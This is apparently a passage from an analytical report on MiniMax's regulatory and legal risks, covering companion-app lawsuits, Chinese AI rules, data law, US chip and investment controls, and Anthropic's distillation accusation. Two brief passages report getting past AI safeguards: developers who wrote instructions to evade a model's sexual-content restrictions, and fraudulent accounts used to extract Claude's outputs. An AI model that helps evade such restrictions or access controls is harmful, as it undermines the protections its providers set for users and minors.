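Talkie has so far attracted less legal action than some of its rivals. MiniMax was not among the 12 recipients listed in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* when 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about sexual conversations with children. The law firm Gibbs Mura was still investigating possible claims over Talkie in 2026, and its page names no suit against the app.

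MiniMax reported no material contingent liabilities (possible debts that depend on future events) as of the end of June 2026, before the second removal. This is weak evidence that nobody had made a claim, because the company reported the same while the Hollywood studios were suing it.

Apple and Google received the attorneys general's letter, and families have begun to sue app stores as well as app makers. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Californian mother sued Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a rival companion app, in December 2026. She alleges that a YouTube advert led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, which the child could download without an age warning. If such suits succeed, Apple and Google will have a financial reason to remove companion apps sooner, so Talkie could lose its downloads because of a case against a competitor.

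### The comparison with Character.AI

Character.AI, an American app that also lets people talk with AI characters, has faced most of the claims on MiniMax's list. A wrongful-death suit in 2024 alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Several states then began investigating. In January 2026, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

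Character.AI went into bankruptcy that October. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and users' data in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They noted that Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features, but considered the measures incomplete and easy for a buyer to reverse. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over US$32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. It is unclear how far the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, since the company also had computing costs and had lost some of its young audience.

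MiniMax is much less likely to fail for the same reason. Character.AI depended on its companion service, while MiniMax now earns most of its revenue from developers and enterprises. MiniMax no longer reports revenue from Talkie and Xingye separately, but at their 2025 rate they would have earned about US$12.5 million in the first half of 2026, or 11% of the company's total revenue. Part of that would have come from Xingye in mainland China.

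MiniMax could therefore close Talkie and survive, an option Character.AI did not have with its main product. Like the studios, American families might have trouble collecting damages abroad. But closing the app would not end claims over past harm, and MiniMax would still need Apple and Google to distribute Hailuo AI and its other apps.

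## Content, data and trade rules in China and abroad

Xingye, the mainland version of Talkie, is subject to China's internet regulator, which checks AI services before the public can use them. China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that regulators have instead issued rules for particular technologies and uses, on top of existing laws on cybersecurity and personal data.

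### China's rules on generative AI

MiniMax's risk factors focus on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them China's first binding regulation on the technology. The measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface for developers. They don't apply to research or to services with no users in the mainland, so they cover Xingye but not Talkie.

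A provider must train its models on data from lawful sources. If the data includes personal information, the provider needs each person's consent or another legal ground. It must also run a complaints channel and publish its procedures and response times. When it finds illegal content, it must stop generating that content, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

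The Interim Measures also make a provider responsible, as a producer of online content, for what its model generates. MiniMax's argument in California that Hailuo AI's users make the videos is therefore much weaker in China.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. The developers had reportedly written instructions to get around the model's restrictions on sexual content. A company that tries to filter such content is in a better position, but the case suggests that any business selling romantic chatbots in China faces some risk of prosecution.

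MiniMax tells investors that internet companies may not display content that is illegal, obscene, superstitious, fraudulent, violent or defamatory, or that harms "the national dignity of certain countries". It has measures to find and restrict prohibited material but admits it cannot guarantee that they will catch everything in time. No filter on a large model could guarantee that, so readers learn little about how good MiniMax's filters are. The risk factors include neither a failure rate nor a record of past orders from regulators, either of which would have been more useful.

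*Regulatory Overview*, a chapter in another company's 2026 Hong Kong listing document, lists warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspension of the service as penalties for breaking the Interim Measures. Suspension would probably cost MiniMax the most, and the potential loss has grown with its mainland revenue.

### Registration and labelling

A company must make separate filings for its generative AI service and its algorithm before launching a public chatbot in China, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). Under the algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register and undergo a security assessment. The rules also ban algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending.

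In August 2023, MiniMax became one of the first companies to clear China's regulatory process for generative AI. It still has to keep its filings up to date and assess new products that can influence public opinion. A delay could hold up a launch in mainland China while competitors abroad release their models. MiniMax doesn't discuss this possibility in its risk factors, although it describes the rules in the Prospectus's chapter on regulation.

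Labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must label AI-generated text, audio, images and video in a way that people can see or hear, and the label must remain when a user downloads the file. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content.

If a user asks, the provider may supply a file without the visible label, as long as its user agreement sets out the user's responsibilities and it keeps a record of the request. The user must then declare that the content is AI-generated before publishing it. This exception matters to a video service like Hailuo AI because advertisers and film-makers may not want a label across their work. MiniMax tells investors only that some outputs "may feature our proprietary watermarks", which doesn't show whether it meets the Chinese standard.

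### New rules for human-like AI

On 27 December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that, like MiniMax's Xingye, imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft came out six days after MiniMax's post-hearing document and four days before the Prospectus.

The regulator appears to have adopted the rules since then. Shi (2026), in *China and Asia Pacific*, lists interim measures on "AI Personified Interactive" services in a timeline of China's AI regulations. The requirements below come from the December draft, and the final version may differ.

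Under the draft, a provider would have to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence, and have a person take over the conversation if a user talks explicitly of suicide
- offer a mode for minors, and get a guardian's consent before giving a minor emotional companionship
- let users leave easily, without the character trying to keep them talking
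- get separate consent before using conversations to train its models

A service would also need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. MiniMax doesn't report Xingye's users separately, but both apps together have about 20 million monthly users, so Xingye very probably exceeds the threshold.

The two-hour reminder should cost MiniMax little, because average use of the two apps is well under two hours a day. Human intervention would be more expensive because it requires trained staff at all hours. The training rule could slow product improvements. MiniMax told investors that its growing number of users supplies "valuable feedback" for rapid development, but many may refuse to let the company train on intimate conversations.

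China's Interim Measures already required providers to take effective steps to stop minors from becoming overly dependent on generative AI or addicted to it. MiniMax left this duty out of the long summary of the Measures in its risk factors, though it warned about emotional dependence elsewhere in the chapter.

### Licences held outside the company

MiniMax also depends on licences that it doesn't hold. A company needs an internet content licence to run certain commercial apps and websites in China, and foreigners generally may not own more than half of a licence holder. MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company, so until June 2025 it used contracts to control Shanghai MiniMax, the Chinese company that held the licences.

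In a reorganisation before the listing, MiniMax acquired Shanghai MiniMax outright, and two other Shanghai companies took over the licensed role. These companies hold the licences and handle day-to-day operations such as uploading content, while MiniMax develops the technology. Yan Junjie, the founder, owns 99% of one company, which wholly owns the other. The two companies acquired the domain names xingyeai.com and hailuoai.com, along with two software copyrights that they now share with MiniMax, for RMB4.36 million.

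MiniMax says in the Prospectus that it could easily buy similar services from others and that losing these two suppliers would not materially harm the business. It could probably find another licensed operator, but moving Xingye to a new company and web address might still interrupt the service. The arrangement also puts the founder on both sides of a contract that the mainland apps rely on. MiniMax discloses this under its reorganisation and connected transactions, but the risk factors in the post-hearing document have no entry on it.

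### Personal data

MiniMax's risk factors have no heading on privacy law. They cover personal data mainly as something that hackers, careless staff or a payment company might leak. MiniMax also lists privacy claims among the challenges for a growing company, and gives privacy as one reason a government might block an app store. The chapter mentions China's Personal Information Protection Law only in its summary of the generative AI rules, and names no European or American privacy law.

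This could mislead an investor about the source of the risk. A company can break privacy law without a security breach, for example by collecting too much personal information, training models on it without a legal basis, or letting staff in another country access it. Companion apps are especially exposed because users tell the characters about their health, relationships and sex lives.

The filing's chapter on regulation covers China's Cybersecurity Law, Civil Code and Personal Information Protection Law. MiniMax's *Documents Delivered to the Registrar of Companies* lists legal opinions on data compliance from Jingtian & Gongcheng for China, ZwillGen for the United States and Shook Lin & Bok for Singapore. MiniMax put the opinions on its website for 14 days. The list gives only their subjects, so it is evidence that lawyers examined data compliance but doesn't show whether they found problems.

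The list includes no opinion on European law, although MiniMax has users in more than 200 countries and regions. A company that breaches the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Since 4% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue is US$3.2 million, the €20 million limit (about US$23 million) applies, which is 29% of that year's revenue.

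Sending data to China is a particular risk. In May 2025, Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate protection. MiniMax also runs services from China for foreign users. In its risk factors, it does not tell investors where it stores users' data or whether its staff in China can see it.

A Singapore subsidiary does not remove this risk. That subsidiary, Nanonoble, issues the privacy policy for MiniMax's app and website, which was updated on 9 December 2025 and has a separate section for residents of Singapore (MiniMax, 2025). But if engineers in Shanghai can open a European user's conversations on a server in Singapore, European law can still treat that access as a transfer to China.

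China restricts data transfers in the other direction. A company that sends personal information about more than a million people out of the mainland in a year generally needs to pass a government security assessment, and for sensitive information the threshold is 10,000 people. MiniMax could avoid the assessment by keeping Xingye's data in China, but that would make it harder to combine the data with Talkie's to improve the model behind both apps.

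### Americans' data and the lack of cyber insurance

The US Justice Department has restricted Chinese access to large collections of Americans' personal data since April 2025. Its rule bans American companies from selling such data to "covered persons" and sets security conditions for employment, investment and supply contracts that would give them access to it. For ordinary identifiers, such as device numbers linked to contact details, the rule applies to collections covering more than 100,000 Americans.

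MiniMax is very probably a covered person because its main place of business is in China, and so are Nanonoble and SUBSUP if it owns at least half of each. The rule mainly binds Americans who do business with these companies. A user is unlikely to break it by chatting with a Talkie character, but an American advertising network or analytics company that shares data on many users with MiniMax might. Those partners could respond by ending their contracts, which would hurt Talkie because advertising has been its largest source of income. MiniMax does not mention the rule in its risk factors.

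MiniMax discloses that it has no insurance for cybersecurity incidents. If hackers stole users' conversations, the company would have to pay for the investigation, fines and any settlement itself. The loss could be large even if few users sued, since people may be reluctant to confide in a companion app that has leaked other users' conversations.

### Export controls on chips

American export controls matter more to MiniMax than tariffs do. The company needs large numbers of chips to train its models and run its apps, and the United States requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Tariffs hardly affect MiniMax because it doesn't ship physical goods to the United States.

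MiniMax mostly rents computing power from cloud companies. It told investors that it had developed its products without directly using material American software or technology, and that its research did not rely on American technology "to any material extent". But it also warned that export controls could prevent its Chinese suppliers from buying hardware, which could materially harm its own operations.

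MiniMax's warning is more convincing than its reassurance. In its technical report on M1, a language model released in June 2025, MiniMax wrote that it had used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for one stage of training. Nvidia, an American company, designed the H800 for the Chinese market, and the United States restricted its export in October 2023. MiniMax may have used the word "directly" because it rented the chips, but its research still relied on them. MiniMax argued that it could replace the American service providers for its international business, but this does not show that Chinese cloud companies could easily replace Nvidia.

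MiniMax's account of the controls was also out of date when it was published. The company described the licence requirement Washington imposed on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but not the decision that July to start granting licences. In December 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for it case by case. These changes eased American restrictions on chip sales to Chinese cloud companies, although Beijing had discouraged the companies from buying some Nvidia products.

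In January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that could affect MiniMax more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote use of restricted chips as well as their export. If it became law, a Chinese company could lose access to advanced chips that it rents in Singapore or another country.

MiniMax also warned about the Affiliate Rule, which extends American export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The United States suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, so it came back into force in November 2026 unless Washington extended the suspension. MiniMax's shareholders are unlikely to bring it under the rule. The Chinese technology group Alibaba, one of its largest outside investors, held only about 15% before the listing. The rule is more likely to affect MiniMax through a cloud or hardware supplier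 with a blacklisted parent.

MiniMax's sanctions lawyers advised that the company was not under sanctions and had complied with American export controls in all material respects. If the United States later blacklisted MiniMax, suppliers would need a licence to provide it with American technology, and others might stop dealing with it as a precaution.

### American investors

Since January 2025, the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Americans must report some investments to the US Treasury and may not make others. MiniMax told investors that it was likely to be a "covered foreign person", meaning a company the rule applies to, and that Americans would probably be allowed to buy its shares but have to report the purchase.

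The difference depends partly on how much computing a company used to train its models. An investment is notifiable if the company develops a model trained with more than 10²³ operations, and prohibited above 10²⁵. Certain uses, such as military ones, can also lead to a ban at lower levels. MiniMax did not tell investors how close it was to the limit, but they can make a rough estimate from its technical reports. The usual method is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active for each token and by the number of training tokens. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters and had about 18.9 trillion tokens of training, including that of the model it was built on:

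6 × 45.9 billion × 18.9 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴

This is about half the limit for a prohibited investment, before counting M1's final stage of training. MiniMax was therefore probably right that investing in its shares was notifiable rather than prohibited in 2025, but a model with twice as much training could have made it prohibited. The company acknowledged that its technology might develop in a way that triggered the ban.

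The rule matters less to most shareholders now that MiniMax is listed, because it exempts many purchases of publicly traded shares. It could still affect a private sale of new shares or convertible debt to American funds, which MiniMax may need to raise money given the size of its losses.

MiniMax warned that the US government might narrow the exemption for traded shares. It cited presidential memoranda from early 2025, but not the outbound investment law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, three days before the post-hearing document appeared. The law gives the restrictions a firmer legal basis and extends them to more technologies, but keeps an exemption for publicly traded securities. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write the detailed rules, so the exact limits may still change.

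### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026, six weeks after the listing, the American AI company Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. It alleged that the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. Many companies do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it does not sell access in China.

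Anthropic said that MiniMax had mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic based the accusation on its own account records and technical data, which outsiders cannot check, and it competes with MiniMax for customers. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's models.

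None of MiniMax's risk factors describes such a dispute. The closest is a warning that its training data might include trade secrets or material allegedly scraped from websites in breach of their terms. MiniMax presents this as a source of intellectual property claims, but Anthropic would struggle to sue for copyright infringement over Claude's answers, because American copyright law generally does not protect text written by a machine alone. Anthropic could more naturally claim breach of contract or unauthorised access to its computers.

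Anthropic's accusation could hurt MiniMax more through lost customers and government action than through the courts. It centres on coding, which has helped make the Open Platform and enterprise services MiniMax's largest source of revenue. Foreign businesses might avoid a supplier accused of fraud, and American officials could cite the accusation as a reason to put MiniMax on an export blacklist.
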